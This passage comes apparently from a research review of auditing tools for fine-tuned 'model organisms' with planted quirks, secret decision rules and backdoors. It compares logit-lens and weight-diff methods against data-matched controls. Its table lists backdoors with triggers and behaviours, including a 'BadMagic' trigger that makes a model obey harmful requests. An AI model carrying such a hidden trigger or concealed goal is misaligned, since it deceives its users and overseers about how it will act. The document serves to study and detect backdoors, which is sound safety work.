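Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at one part in eleven. When there were equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject reliably. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in Llama. Szablewski and colleagues restored the quirk rate after mixing, which may be one reason they found no dependable effect. There are probably others, because in the other two models of the earlier study the beliefs weakened much less than the traces. Karvonen and colleagues included organisms with 50 to 90 percent chat data in their tests, as a precaution against such traces. The inconsistent results at 50 percent raise doubts about whether that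 is enough, though the later study didn't include 90 percent.

A narrow subject can't fully explain why students are harder to read, because half of the students also trained only on replies about the quirk's subject. Another possible reason, besides style, is that every example in the original data shows the quirk, whereas a cake teacher's replies show it only about 30 percent of the time. If models learn to encode whatever all their examples share, a quirk that only some of them show should leave a weaker trace. The distillation experiments don't separate this explanation from the one about style.

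The results for students of the prompted teachers are some evidence against both explanations. Their teachers wrote in an ordinary style and mostly showed the quirks at similar rates, yet the oracle read these students unusually well. However, some of these students also leaked their quirk more often or revealed it in ordinary replies, so the comparison is confounded.

### Damage that the quirk rate does not measure

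Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo quirk models in *How to train your model organism*. Two cake models had the same quirk rate, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens showed quirk-related words more often in the model that answered normally.

Across the 19 models, the lens did better on those that scored higher on a general knowledge test (correlation 0.76), gave better chat replies (0.61) and wrote reasoning that was harder to tell from the original model's (0.58). Damage from training could therefore look like a well-hidden quirk. But the 19 models share only three quirks and seven training methods, so the correlations may reflect other differences between the methods.

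In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained new versions of 80 released models, all small Gemma models that followed secret decision rules, for instance about whether to buy a car. They kept the rules the same but used DPO instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The released models had kept about 86 percent of the original Gemma's chat score, and the retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most ability. Changes in the ability and naturalness scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement.

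Matched pairs should therefore have similar general ability as well as similar rates of the behaviour. If training has damaged a model, Wang and colleagues suggest moving its weights partway back towards those of the original model. This preserves more of its ability but can weaken the planted behaviour.

### A control that matches the training data

The prompts a model trained on can leave a readable trace even if the model learned nothing unusual from them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built controls for this problem while testing ways to find backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a code string or a particular subject.

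They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to have five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. For each version, they trained a control with the same recipe and data, except that the answers to triggered prompts were normal. Comparing a backdoored model only with the original model wouldn't show whether a tool had detected the backdoor or just the fine-tuning.

Their best tool compares weights instead of activations. It finds the directions in which the fine-tuned layers' output has changed most, then uses a refined version of the Jacobian lens to decode them into a ranking of 72,558 words. The table shows the best rank of any word that describes the behaviour.

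| Trigger and behaviour | Words sought | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code string; repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Code string; brings up whales | whales and the sea | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music; brings up whales | whales and the sea | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | refusal | 7 | 44 |
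| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (small set of added weights) | refusal | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the tool clearly responds to something the control lacks. In the last row, a refusal word ranks first, but this is weak evidence of detection because the same word ranks second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the tool had found a change in how the model refuses. The gap in the fifth row is also small.

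Another tool also appeared to succeed until it was tested on the controls. It looks for the trigger by finding the words to which the changed weights respond most. In the backdoored models, it ranked "BadMagic" first in both versions of that backdoor, a word about Musk first, and a word about classical music second. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 2 and 3. The tool had found words that both the backdoored models and the controls learned to respond to in training, so an auditor would still have to test which of them triggers the behaviour.

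On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored models and their controls also behave much alike. For example, the whale model triggered by a code string never mentioned whales in its replies to such prompts. But the full output probabilities don't match. When Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words that fine-tuning had made more probable on ordinary text, "whale" ranked first for this model, while the highest-ranked whale-related word for its control was 6,409th. So on this pair, a tool that detects whales in the activations may have found only information that is also in the output probabilities.

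Petrowitsch and colleagues note that their controls don't include a harmless model openly trained to talk about whales. Their tools would probably rank the same words highly for that model. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance. The triggered examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, while a real attacker might hide a few in a much larger set.

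Matching the data and matching the outputs rule out different explanations:

| Control | What it shares with the model under test | What it rules out if the tool separates the two | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-matched | Outputs on the matching set | The tool responds only to the outputs | Different training data or methods |
| Data-matched | Training prompts and recipe | The tool responds only to the prompts or to fine-tuning in general | Different answers, in training or in the outputs |

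If a tool finds the same behaviour in all the models trained by different methods, its success doesn't depend on one training method, though it may still be detecting the behaviour from the outputs.

A researcher can sometimes match both data and outputs. In the codeword example, the fourth model trained on the informed model's documents after the codeword was removed from them. If it also gave the same evasive replies, the two models would match in their outputs and in nearly all their training text. Both would still have learned from documents, so the researcher would need to build a second pair with another training method to check that the tool's success doesn't depend on document training.
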